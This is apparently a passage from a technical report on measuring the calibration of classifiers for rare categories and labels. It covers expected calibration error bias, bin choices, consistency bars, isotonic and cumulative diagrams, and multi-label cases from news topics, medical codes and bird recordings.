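Suppose two bands are perfectly calibrated, a frequent one with 10,000 predictions and a rare one with 100. If each has ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and confidences around 0.8, the frequent band will have an ECE of about 0.01 and the rare band about 0.10. A table of these two numbers would make the classifier look ten times worse calibrated on rare categories.

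The bias depends on the number of bins as well as the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues explain that in the squared version of the error, each bin contributes a bias of order 1/n, where n is now the total number of predictions, so B bins add up to a bias of order B/n. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this bias if the number of bins grows in proportion. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the number of predictions per bin stays bounded as the bins get narrower, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated classifier never falls to zero. In the paper's simulations, binned errors at this "noise floor" were about the same for calibrated and miscalibrated data.

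This inflation is smaller when the bin is badly miscalibrated. The expected squared gap is the true gap squared plus p(1 − p)/n. If answers at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, ten predictions give an expected squared gap of 0.04 + 0.024, whose root is 25 points instead of 20. With ten predictions, a calibrated bin shows a gap of about 10 points instead of 0, so the bias does most harm when testing whether a bin is miscalibrated at all.

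### How many bins, and where to put them

About 200 predictions per bin is a reasonable minimum for a diagram from which people will read gaps of five to ten points. Based on the standard error, 95% of observed shares in a bin that size fall within 5.5 points of the truth at a confidence of 0.8, and within 3 points at 0.95. Halving these margins takes four times as many predictions. No accepted standard exists. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, leave the minimum number per bin as an open question and suggest choosing it based on how large a fault the test should be able to detect.

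For a category that the classifier predicts on 1% of items, filling one bin with 200 predictions takes 20,000 test items, and filling ten bins takes 200,000. Kranzlein and colleagues' estimate of 1,000 predictions per tag would fill five bins. A test set of 10,000 items contains about 100 predictions of the category, enough for half a bin. Plotting a single point at the category's mean confidence is then more honest than spreading those 100 predictions over ten bins.

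Large calibration errors can be detected with less data than small ones. In the first example of this report, 140 of 200 rare predictions at 0.95 were right, a gap of 16 standard errors. If there had been only ten predictions and seven had been right, the result would still suggest a fault, because a calibrated classifier would get seven or fewer right only 1.2% of the time. But if we check 100 calibrated categories with ten such predictions each, we should expect about one to do that badly by chance.

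Equal-width bins work poorly for bands with few predictions. A classifier's confidences tend to crowd into part of the scale, so some bins hold most of the data and others hold three or four predictions. Matsubara and colleagues point out that the share of positives in a sparse bin is unreliable, and that if nearly all predictions fall into one bin, the ECE amounts to comparing the overall average prediction with the overall share of positives. They compared five classifiers on an imbalanced data set about abalone, a shellfish. With equal-width bins, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) had the lowest ECE, at 0.0127. With equal-count bins, a neural network had the lowest, at 0.0122, compared with 0.0177 for the forest.

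Equal-count bins have about the same noise in every point, which makes them the better default for a rare band. However, a bin may have to cover a wide range of confidence, say from 0.4 to 0.75, to include enough predictions, and opposite errors inside that range can cancel. When comparing bands, it also makes sense to set the bin limits using the rare band's predictions and apply the same limits to the frequent band. Otherwise the top fifth of predictions may start at 0.9 in one band and at 0.99 in the other.

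However, putting the same number of forecasts in each bin doesn't make the diagram stable. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins. The three diagrams differed drastically, and one had a sharp spike that rested on a bin with few forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that bins with equal counts are unstable too, typically because several forecasts share the same value at the border between two bins, and that this can happen even in large data sets.

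Dimitriadis and colleagues work out the trade-off in choosing the number of bins when each bin holds the same number of predictions. With m bins and n predictions, the sampling variance of a point grows like m/n, while the squared error from averaging over a wide bin shrinks like 1/m². The two balance when m grows like the cube root of n. Setting m equal to the cube root of n gives ten bins for 1,000 predictions but only about four for 50. The usual ten or fifteen bins for a whole test set are therefore too many for most rare bands.

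Kängsepp and colleagues use the test data to choose the number of bins. They divide the test set into parts, draw the diagram on some of them with various numbers of bins, and keep the number that best predicts the outcomes in the part left out. A diagram with too many bins predicts those outcomes poorly because it follows random fluctuations that don't recur in new data. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, extend the idea to choosing between any two ways of estimating the squared calibration error. For each of two independent predictions, they take the stated probability minus the outcome. The product of these two differences is, on average, the product of the two true calibration gaps, so a good estimator should predict such products well on held-out pairs. Both methods use part of the test data to choose the estimator, and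 a band with a few dozen predictions has little data to spare. Gruber and Bach say that definitively choosing the best bins for a given data set and classifier remains an open challenge.

### Intervals and consistency bars

A point needs an interval that shows how much chance could have moved it. There are two kinds, and they answer different questions.

A binomial confidence interval around the observed share gives the range of true accuracies compatible with the data. If all five predictions in a bin are right, the exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%. If four are right, it runs from 28% to 99.5%. Both intervals include 0.95, but they also include accuracies at which the classifier would be badly overconfident. The textbook formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because it estimates the standard error from the observed share. For five right out of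 five, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval and Wilson's interval avoid this problem.

A consistency bar goes around the diagonal instead. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced these bars for weather forecasts in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, to show how likely the observed shares would be if the stated probabilities were reliable. In outline, one assumes that every stated confidence is correct, uses it to mark each prediction randomly as right or wrong, and recomputes the share of right predictions in each bin. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated shares form the bar. For the five predictions at 0.95, the bar runs from 80% to 100%, so a point at 80% is unremarkable but a point at 60% lies outside.

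The method works with any bins, and because it uses each prediction's own confidence, it doesn't assume that all predictions in a bin have the same confidence. The software described in R Documentation's *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts* computes the bars from 500 resamples by default. Only about a dozen simulated values then determine each end of a 95% bar, so several thousand resamples would be better.

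Consistency bars are the right choice for the question of whether a calibrated classifier could have produced this diagram. For a rare band they are easy to misread, since nearly every point falls inside its bar when the bars are long. That is a lack of evidence against calibration and not evidence for it. Someone who needs to know how bad the accuracy might be should look at the confidence interval, which in the example reaches down to 48% even though all five answers were right. (The number of labels that a particular decision calls for is a separate matter.)

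Points will also fall outside their bars by chance. A diagram with three bands of ten bins each has 30 points, and if all are calibrated, one or two should still lie outside 95% bars. A single point outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, unless it is far outside. Several neighbouring points of the rare band on the same side of the diagonal are stronger evidence, even if each is inside its bar.

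Matsubara and colleagues turn such tests into a measure of calibration. For every prediction, a binomial test checks whether its stated probability is compatible with the outcomes in its bin, and the measure is the percentage of predictions that fail. They designed it for imbalanced data, where the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies can be tiny simply because the probabilities are tiny. But it is unsuitable for comparing bands of different sizes, because it tends to make a rare band look better calibrated than a frequent band with the same fault, which is the opposite of the ECE's bias. Suppose answers at 0.8 are right only 70% of the time. A test at the 5% level almost always detects this with 1,000 predictions in the bin, but only about 15% of the time with ten.

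### Diagrams without bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by assuming only that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. Their method fits the non-decreasing curve that comes closest to the outcomes, a technique called isotonic regression. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand. One sorts the predictions by confidence and writes a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, one merges the two and gives both their average, and repeats this until the values never fall. Seven predictions might go as follows:

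| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted accuracy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each stretch with the same fitted value acts as a bin whose limits the data determine. One of the forecasting systems at Niamey bases its probabilities on 52 parallel simulations. For this system, the method put all forecasts between 21/52 and 42/52 into one stretch. It rained on 48% of those days, although the stated probabilities ranged from 40% to 81%.

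In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, these diagrams were closer to the truth than binned ones at every sample size tested, except that a very small number of bins did slightly better when the true curve was nearly flat. This exception may matter for rare categories, because a classifier that has seen few examples of a category may be about as accurate at a confidence of 0.9 as at 0.6. Kängsepp and colleagues also report that isotonic curves, and some smoother ones fitted to the test data, were typically closer to the true relation than ordinary binned diagrams.

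The isotonic diagram removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the noise. In the small example, the fitted accuracy is 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end, which reflects single predictions rather than the classifier. The accompanying measure of miscalibration can't be negative, so chance inflates it in small samples, as it does the ECE. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw consistency or confidence bands around the curve, using resampling when the data set is small. The method suits bands that contain perhaps a hundred predictions or more, when the shape of the curve matters and a binned diagram would change with the choice of bins.

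Cumulative plots use no bins either. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence, from S₁ to Sₙ, and write Rⱼ = 1 if answer j is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then plot the running total

Cₖ = (1/n) × Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ)

against k/n. The slope of this line is the calibration gap. A flat stretch means good calibration, and a falling one means overconfidence. If confidence is 10 points too high for half of a band's predictions, the line falls by about 0.05 over that half. Each individual step is very noisy, but the eye averages over long stretches, so the reader can choose the resolution after seeing the plot.

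The line's largest distance from zero summarizes the plot in one number. If the classifier is calibrated, this distance scales with σ = √(Σ Sⱼ(1 − Sⱼ))/n. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that in large samples it averages 1.25σ and exceeds about 2.24σ only 5% of the time. With 200 predictions around a confidence of 0.8, σ is 0.028, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the line moves more than about 0.063 from zero. The fault just described moves it by 0.05 and would often go undetected. With 1,000 predictions, the threshold falls to 0.028 and the same fault would usually be detected.

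They applied ordinary binned errors and cumulative plots to ImageNet. For all 1,281,167 images together, the binned error was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins. For single categories with 1,300 images each, it varied enormously even with modest changes in the number of bins. (They selected these images by true category, so the single-category diagrams say little about calibration, for the reason given in the lynx example. They also used training images and weighted bins by width instead of by count. None of this explains away the instability.)

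*Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) describes a related plot that compares each member of a group with the average outcome of all cases with nearly the same score, and accumulates the differences. Applied to a rare band, the plot would show whether the classifier's answers are right less often for rare categories than for the whole test set at the same stated confidence, but not whether either is calibrated. In Tygert's simulated example, the group had 5,000 members out of 50,000 and deviated from the population in a narrow notch near a score of 0.25. The cumulative plot showed the notch clearly, while diagrams with ten bins smeared it out and one with 50 equally full bins showed it among a lot of random oscillation.

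Such a summary in units of σ measures how certain a deviation is, not how large it is. The journal version of *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* reports a deviation of 0.033 for the full ImageNet data, which is modest but equals 112σ because there are over a million predictions. Rare bands typically have larger but less certain deviations, and a deviation of 0.1 might be no more than 2σ.

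### Bias-corrected errors and unstable rankings

If a single number is necessary, one can subtract the part that chance is expected to contribute. Kumar and colleagues take the correction from meteorology. With n_b predictions, mean confidence c_b and share right a_b in bin b, and N predictions in all, the corrected squared error is

Σ_b (n_b / N) × [ (a_b − c_b)² − a_b(1 − a_b)/(n_b − 1) ]

The last term estimates the sampling variance of the bin's share. If six of ten predictions at 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.04, the correction is 0.24/9 = 0.027, and the corrected estimate is 0.013. If seven are right, the corrected estimate is −0.013. A squared error can't be negative, but setting negative estimates to zero in each bin would bring the bias back. The correction needs at least two predictions in each bin and is useless for judging a single small bin. It works best for a total over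 many bins, where the errors of the individual estimates largely cancel.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed to estimate the calibration error to within a given percentage grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and with the number of bins itself for the plain one. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network by drawing 1,000 samples of each of several sizes from 7,000 test images. The corrected estimates came much closer to the value for all 7,000 images, especially with small samples or many bins. The proof covers classifiers that output a limited number of distinct probabilities. For continuous confidences, the correction removes the noise but can't recover errors that cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for the ordinary ECE, but without a proof.

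The same reasoning applies to the tagger results of Kranzlein and colleagues. Sampling variance can't exceed 0.25/n, so the rarest group's error after correction is at least .047 in lexical semantic recognition and .037 in CCG supertagging. Both are above the errors of the most frequent groups, which a correction could only lower. So small-sample bias doesn't explain the difference between the groups, although the corrected figures still have some random error.

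Rankings of classifiers can also depend on the number of bins. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine image classifiers on CIFAR-100, saved many intermediate versions during training, recalibrated each version, and measured its calibration on 5,000 test images. For versions of one small network, the relation between accuracy and the usual confidence-based error reversed when the number of bins went from 5 to 2,000. With 2,000 bins, each bin holds 2.5 predictions on average, so the measure mostly reflects sampling noise.

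Lu and colleagues give an example in which this favours a worse classifier. Suppose n items have true probabilities 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A classifier that predicts these values exactly spreads its predictions over all m bins and has a measured error of order √(m/n). A classifier that always predicts 0.5 puts everything into one bin and has an error of order 1/√n, so it looks better calibrated even though its predictions don't distinguish between items. The same effect can occur between bands if a classifier's confidences vary in one band and are nearly constant in the other.

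To remedy this, they square both each bin's gap and its weight, which gives Σ_b (n_b/N)² × (a_b − c_b)². Chance then contributes the same amount on average however many bins there are, and the rankings stayed stable in their experiments. For the confidence in the top answer, they add a small further term. This works for choosing between classifiers on the same test data, but not for comparing a rare band with a frequent one. The chance contribution still shrinks as N grows, so a smaller band gets a larger value even if both are perfectly calibrated. Lu and colleagues also restrict their guarantees to classifiers that are already nearly calibrated, and warn that the guarantees may not hold for language models after instruction tuning.

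### Comparing bands of equal size

The most direct way to make a rare and a frequent band comparable is to give them the same number of predictions. The experiment by Kumar and colleagues, with its repeated samples of different sizes, is a close model for this. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Choose the bins and the measure before looking at the results.
2. Count the rare band's predictions in each bin.
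3. From each bin of the frequent band, draw the same number of predictions at random, without replacement.
4. Compute the measure for this reduced frequent band.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times and note the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
6. Check whether the rare band's value lies outside this range.

Sampling bin by bin matters because confidence is usually distributed differently in the two bands. Outcomes are noisier for predictions around 0.6 than for those around 0.95, so a rare band with many low-confidence predictions would have a larger measured error even if both bands had the same number of predictions.

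Suppose the bin at 0.9 has 4,000 frequent predictions, of which 3,560 (89%) are right, and 50 rare ones, of which 38 (76%) are right. The gaps from 90% are 1 point and 14 points. Random draws of 50 frequent predictions have an average absolute gap of 3.5 points, so having only 50 predictions accounts for some of the difference. But the middle 95% of the draws have between 80% and 96% right, and fewer than 1% do as badly as the rare band, so its gap is too large for the small number of predictions to explain. If 41 had been right, an 8-point gap, the rare band would have been inside the range.

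A value outside the range means the classifier's calibration differs between the bands. The frequent band might be the miscalibrated one, so consistency bars are a better way to check whether the rare band is miscalibrated. A value inside the range means the data don't show a difference between the bands, but with 50 predictions, a real difference of several points could still exist.

The comparison assumes that the 50 rare predictions are independent, but they may not be. Suppose 30 of them are for lynx, with 19 right, and the other 20 are spread over twelve categories, with 19 right. Then lynx predictions at 0.9 are right 63% of the time and the others 95%, so the apparent overconfidence on rare categories comes from lynx alone. If many of the lynx pictures came from one badly placed camera, even those 30 predictions provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would.

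Resampling whole categories reveals this kind of dependence. One draws 13 categories at random from the 13 in the band, with replacement, takes all predictions of each category drawn (twice if it comes up twice), and computes the gap. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an interval that shows how much the result depends on which categories are in the band. In this example, about 35% of the draws contain no lynx, and in most of these the overconfidence disappears. The interval therefore includes zero, whereas resampling the 50 predictions one by one would have given an interval well below zero. With only 13 categories the interval is crude, and plotting lynx as one point and the other twelve categories together as another is more informative.

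## Why a small average error can hide wrong confidence in rare labels

When only the top answer counts, a rare category has few predictions to check. When several answers can be right at once, the classifier gives every item a separate probability for every category, so even the rarest category has as many probabilities as there are test items. Nearly all of them are correctly close to zero, though, which leaves few higher probabilities to check.

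Researchers call the categories in such tasks labels, and an item without a given label is a negative for that label. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital notes in which a typical note has about 16 of 8,930 possible medical codes. This means 99.8% of all pairs of a note and a code are negatives. Most of these are easy, since a note about a broken wrist gives no reason to suspect malaria. An error averaged over all items therefore mostly measures how well the classifier handles easy negatives.

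### A 40-point gap with an error of 0.0004

As an illustration, take a label that applies to 100 of 100,000 items, and a classifier that gives only two different scores for it:

| Score | Items | Items with the label | Share with the label | Gap | Weight in the ECE | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99,900 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

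The ECE is only 0.0004, but predictions with a score of 0.9 are wrong half the time instead of one time in ten. A reliability diagram for this label with equal-width bins would show this error as a point 40 percentage points below the diagonal. The ECE is low because it weights that gap by the bin's small share of the items.

Equal-count bins hide the overconfidence in the diagram as well. With ten bins of 10,000 items, the top bin holds the 100 scores of 0.9 and 9,900 scores of 0.0005. Its mean score is 0.0095 and the fraction of its items with the label is 0.0055, so its point lies close to the diagonal. The ECE is again 0.0004.

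The low value follows from the rarity of the label. The gap in a bin can't be larger than the bin's mean score plus its share of items with the label. Averaging over all bins gives

ECE ≤ base rate + mean score

Here the limit is 0.001 + 0.0014 = 0.0024, so the ECE for this label stays small whatever mistakes the classifier makes, as long as its average score is this low. A classifier that gives every item a probability of 0, and so misses all 100 cases, has an ECE of 0.001. If the scores are too low in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, so the ECE equals the base rate minus the mean score.

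The same fault produces a much higher ECE for a common label. Suppose a label applies to 10,000 of the 100,000 items, and the classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 10,000 items, half of which have the label. If its other scores are accurate, the ECE is 0.04, a hundred times as high as for the rare label, although a score of 0.9 is just as misleading in both cases. Easy negatives therefore make rare labels look better calibrated than common ones, while noise in small samples has the opposite effect.

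### Leaving out most of the scores

In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) noticed that tiny probabilities can "wash out" the calibration score when there are many categories, and suggested counting only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Kranzlein and colleagues did this with their taggers. In the example, a threshold of 0.01 removes the 99,900 low scores and gives the correct ECE of 0.4 for the remaining 100.

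The result depends heavily on the threshold, however. Suppose 900 of the low-scored items had a score of 0.02 instead, and 2% of them had the label. A threshold of 0.01 would keep these items, which would outnumber the 100 high scores nine to one, so the ECE would be 0.04. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude them, and the ECE would be 0.4 again. Henning and colleagues also object that a threshold hides every fault below it. If 500 of the items with a score of 0.0005 had the label, the classifier would be missing most of the label's cases and its low scores would be ten times too low, but the ECE above the threshold would still be 0.4.

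*Labels in Extremes* (Ullah, Schultheis and colleagues, 2024) selects scores by rank instead. It studies tasks with thousands to millions of labels, such as tagging documents or recommending products, where a system shows a user only the few highest-scoring labels. Its measure, calibration at k, pools the k highest scores from every item into one set of bins and computes the usual ECE. On Eurlex-4K, a collection of legal documents with 3,956 labels, a classifier called Renee had an error of 0.05% over all labels and 9.25% over the top five. As in the example, a large gap in a small share of the scores barely changes the average. The top five labels account for 0.13% of the scores, so a gap of 9.25 points among them adds only about 0.01 points to the average over all labels.

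They tested nine models on seven data sets and found errors in both directions. Models based on transformers, the design behind current language models, were typically overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones, while linear models were underconfident throughout. Renee's error was larger where labels had fewer training examples:

| Data set | Labels | Training examples per label | Renee's error at k = 5 |
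|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonCat-13K | 13,330 | 449 | 3.6% |
| Eurlex-4K | 3,956 | 21 | 9.25% |
| Wiki-500K | 501,070 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Amazon-670K | 670,091 | 4 | 14.9% |

This fits the idea that scarce examples harm calibration, but the data sets also differ in many other ways. Ullah and colleagues also report that the error keeps increasing up to a data set with 1.7 million labels, which has 32 examples per label, more than Eurlex.

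Choosing k is difficult when the number of correct labels varies. In MIMIC-III, this number has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of about 8, so k = 5 leaves out most of the relevant codes, and a large k includes the easy negatives again.

Calibration at k can also find errors in a classifier that is calibrated for every label. Ullah and colleagues prove this with two equally likely items. Label 1 gets a score of 0.7 on both, and its true probability is 0.8 on the first and 0.6 on the second, so 0.7 is right on average. Label 2 gets accurate scores of 0.9 on the first item and 0.4 on the second. Label 1 therefore ranks highest only on the second item, where 0.7 is too high. The selection uses only the scores, so this isn't an artefact like the lynx problem. Someone who sees only the top label for the second item gets a number that is too high.

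Calibration at k is hardly better than the plain ECE at revealing wrong confidence in a single rare label. With k = 5, the 100,000 items in the example give 500,000 scores. Even if all 100 scores of 0.9 rank among the top five, they add at most 0.00008 to the result, and other labels in the same bin can cancel even that amount. Ullah and colleagues leave the calibration of individual labels to future work.

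### Separate bins for "yes" and "no"

Henning and colleagues keep all the scores but give the items that a classifier assigns to a label as much weight as the items it doesn't. For each label, their method works as follows:

1. Split the test items into those with a score of at least 0.5, which count as "yes" predictions, and those below, which count as "no".
2. Choose a total number of bins b and a minimum bin size. They use 10 bins and at least 5 items per bin.
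3. Sort each side by score and cut it into b/2 bins with equally many items.
4. If the smaller side has too few items for this, use fewer bins. If it can't fill two bins of the minimum size, use one bin for "yes" and one for "no".
5. If the classifier never predicts the label, divide the "no" side into b bins.
6. Take the absolute gap between mean score and observed share in each bin, and average the gaps without weighting them by size.

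The average over all labels is the multi-label expected calibration error. With C labels, M_c bins for label c, and mean score q and observed share a in each bin,

ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ_c (1/M_c) Σ_m |a_cm − q_cm|

In the example, the "yes" side has 100 items in five bins of 20, and the "no" side has five bins of 19,980. The gaps on the "yes" side average 0.4, because the scores are too high in all five bins and half of the 100 items have the label. The gaps on the "no" side are close to zero. The result is (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.2, which is 500 times the ordinary ECE.

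The 0.2 is still only half the gap for the "yes" predictions. When the low scores are accurate, as they usually are for a rare label, doubling the reported error gives an estimate of how far off the "yes" predictions are. The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a value of 0.2 could equally come from scores of 0.6 that are right every time.

The method can't make up for missing data. If a calibrated classifier predicts a label five times, always with a score of 0.8, chance alone puts the observed share off by 13 points on average, which adds about 7 points to the label's error. But the method's bins are much fuller than equal-width bins. On development data from MIMIC-III, 40% of equal-width bins held ten items or fewer, compared with 2% under the new method. For RCV1, a collection of news stories, the figures were 73% and 22%.

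### News topics and medical codes

Henning and colleagues tested their measure on both collections. RCV1 has about 800,000 stories and 103 topics, with about three topics per story. They grouped the labels by number of training examples: frequent (1,000 or more), medium (100 to 999) and rare (fewer than 100). Their main classifier was BERT, a language model from 2018 that they fine-tuned on roughly 20,000 stories, and they compared it with HiDEC, a specialized model that works down the hierarchy of topics. The errors on the 781,261 test stories, in percentage points and averaged over five training runs, were:

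| Model and training | All | Frequent (17 topics) | Medium (50) | Rare (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard loss | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| BERT, examples with the label count double | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| BERT, weights rise with rarity | 14.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| BERT, extra copies of rare examples | 9.4 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| BERT, focal loss | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| HiDEC, its own loss | 9.4 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
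| HiDEC, focal loss | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

Frequent topics had the lowest error in every row. With the standard loss, rare topics did no worse than medium ones, but methods meant to help rare topics made calibration worse for those topics. Giving rarer topics larger weights more than doubled the error for rare topics. This kind of training also raised recall averaged over topics from 66% to 77% and lowered precision from 72% to 61%, which suggests the scores for rare topics became too high. Focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right with high confidence, gave the lowest error in every group and slightly improved classification.

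That success may not carry over to much larger sets of labels. When Ullah and colleagues trained Renee with focal loss on Amazon-670K, its calibration error at k = 5 fell from 15.5% to 11.3%, but the share of its top five labels that were correct also fell, from 40% to 29%.

The RCV1 figures for rare topics are unusually reliable because each of those topics applies to about 1,600 test stories on average. On the small development set, where the average was only four, the standard loss had a lower error for rare topics than focal loss (11.2 versus 13.2 points). On the large test set, the order was reversed. Henning and colleagues also trained the final models on about 12% more data, but sampling noise is the more likely reason for the reversal. The ranking of the models on the test set stayed the same when the researchers varied the number of bins and the minimum bin size between 5 and 20.

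For the medical codes, they used BiomedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, and PLM-ICD, a system built on it that reads long notes in pieces. The test set had only 3,372 notes:

| Model and training | All | Frequent (144 codes) | Medium (877) | Rare (7,909) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedBERT, standard loss | 3.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| BiomedBERT, examples with the code count double | 4.6 | 15.5 | 18.5 | 2.9 |
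| BiomedBERT, extra copies of rare examples | 4.2 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| BiomedBERT, focal loss | 3.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| PLM-ICD, standard loss | 5.9 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| PLM-ICD, focal loss | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Rare codes now seem to be the best calibrated by far. Henning and colleagues explain that many of them are either easy to predict or never predicted. A rare code applies to 1.2 test notes on average. If its score never reaches 0.5, all its bins contain "no" predictions, and its error is usually a small fraction of a percentage point. An average error of 2.2 points could mean that nine codes in ten have an error near zero while the tenth is off by 22 points.

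Easy negatives also affect the average across labels. Rare codes make up 89% of all codes and each code counts equally, so rare codes dominate the overall error. PLM-ICD has a higher overall error than BiomedBERT, 5.9 against 3.8, although its errors are lower for both frequent and medium codes. It also finds more of the codes that apply, and its error for rare codes is probably higher partly because it predicts them more often. A fairer summary for rare codes would include only those that the classifier predicted a minimum number of times, and would state how many it left out.

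Henning and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned classifiers with two general language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to list the topics of a story, either with no examples or after showing them up to 30 similar stories with their topics. They then took the confidence either from the probability of the first token (a word or part of a word) of each topic name, or from a number that the model stated when asked. This test used 5,000 stories. In each cell for a language model, the first figure is for token probabilities and the second for stated confidence:

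| Model | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard loss | 5.0 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| BERT, focal loss | 3.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3, no examples | 14.4 / 13.7 | 19.2 / 18.5 | 29.3 / 24.2 |
| Llama 3.3, similar examples | 4.7 / 4.5 | 7.9 / 8.1 | 9.8 / 10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, no examples | 16.6 / 18.3 | 22.1 / 27.2 | 32.0 / 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, similar examples | 4.7 / 4.2 | 7.4 / 9.8 | 10.8 / 12.5 |

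Examples removed most of the error, and the remaining differences from BERT are small. For rare topics, these differences may be due to chance, since a rare topic applied to only about 11 of these stories and each language model was run only once. The results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The large errors without examples are harder to dismiss. A lack of labelled training examples for rare topics in particular can't be the direct cause, because the models received none for this task. A low base rate may be enough to produce these errors. If a topic applies to 11 of 5,000 stories and a model wrongly assigns it to 1% of the others, about 50 of its roughly 60 predictions will be wrong. The same false alarm rate does little harm to a topic that applies to 700 stories.

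### Rare birds that seem better calibrated

Bird recordings often contain several species at once, and the rare ones tend to matter most for conservation. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested Perch v2, AudioProtoPNet, BirdMAE and a version of ConvNeXt trained on bird sounds on eight sets of expert-annotated field recordings from different places. They computed an ordinary ECE with 15 bins for each species. For Perch v2 and ConvNeXt, the ECE was very low and rose linearly with the species' number of samples. They conclude in the abstract, "Surprisingly, calibration seems to be better for less frequent classes."

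The rise is expected from the arithmetic of easy negatives. Averaged over species, with more weight on common ones, Perch v2 had an ECE of 0.92%, and its average confidence minus the observed share was −0.91%. These are nearly equal in size, so nearly all the error came from scores that were too low. ConvNeXt showed the same pattern, with 1.10% and −1.09%. When nearly all the error comes from low scores, a species' ECE is almost exactly its base rate minus its mean score, and it can't exceed the base rate. Even if the classifier misses a species every time, the limit is 1 percentage point for a species in 1% of clips and 0.01 points for one in 0.01% of clips.

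This also explains why ECE rises linearly with the base rate. If a classifier's scores for each species add up to 20% of the number of clips in which that species occurs, the ECE is 80% of the base rate for common and rare species alike. Rare species have a smaller ECE, but the classifier is equally underconfident about them in relative terms. The linear rise is therefore no evidence that rare species are better calibrated.

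The differences between places follow a similar pattern. Dividing the number of annotations by the number of five-second clips that fit into each set of recordings gives a rough measure of how common the birds are:

| Recordings | Annotations per clip | ECE of Perch v2 |
|---|---|---|
| SSW | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| NES | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| SNE | 0.85 | 6.0% |
| HSN | 0.86 | 10.9% |
| PER | 0.98 | 11.0% |
| UHH | 1.6 | 15.9% |
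| POW | 3.5 | 22.5% |
| NBP | 9.5 | 3.0% |

In seven of the eight sets, more annotations go with a higher ECE. The exception is NBP, which contains less than an hour of sound and in which many annotations may mark repeated calls by the same bird. Perch v2 also identified birds better in NBP than in any other set. Schwinger and colleagues were puzzled that ConvNeXt had similar reliability diagrams for UHH and SSW but an average underconfidence of about 16 points in one and 2 in the other. They attributed this to the very uneven distribution of scores across the bins, which fits the same explanation.

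The measured error also depends on how the bins are weighted. *Beyond Discrimination* (Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2026) gives every occupied bin the same weight because the lowest bin otherwise dominates the ECE for sparse species. By this measure, the uncorrected Perch v2 had an error of 55 points on Australian recordings and 61 points on North American ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.92%, since the recordings differ and the two groups may have converted the model's raw scores to probabilities differently. Equal weighting also makes a bin with three scores count as much as one with a million.

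For rare species, the reliability diagrams are better evidence than the per-species errors. Schwinger and colleagues drew one diagram for the 19 most common species, which make up half of all samples, and another for the rest. Perch v2 and ConvNeXt lay above the diagonal in both, so they were underconfident for common and rare species. AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were overconfident at low scores, and more so for rare species. At high scores they were underconfident, but less so for rare species.

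For these two models, "overconfident on rare species" thus applies only to low scores. A score of 0.05 may have been right in only 1% of clips, which matters to someone who adds up scores to estimate how often a species calls. The diagrams suggest that scores of 0.9 for rare birds were, if anything, slightly too low. Each curve also averages over many species, so it can hide opposite errors among them.

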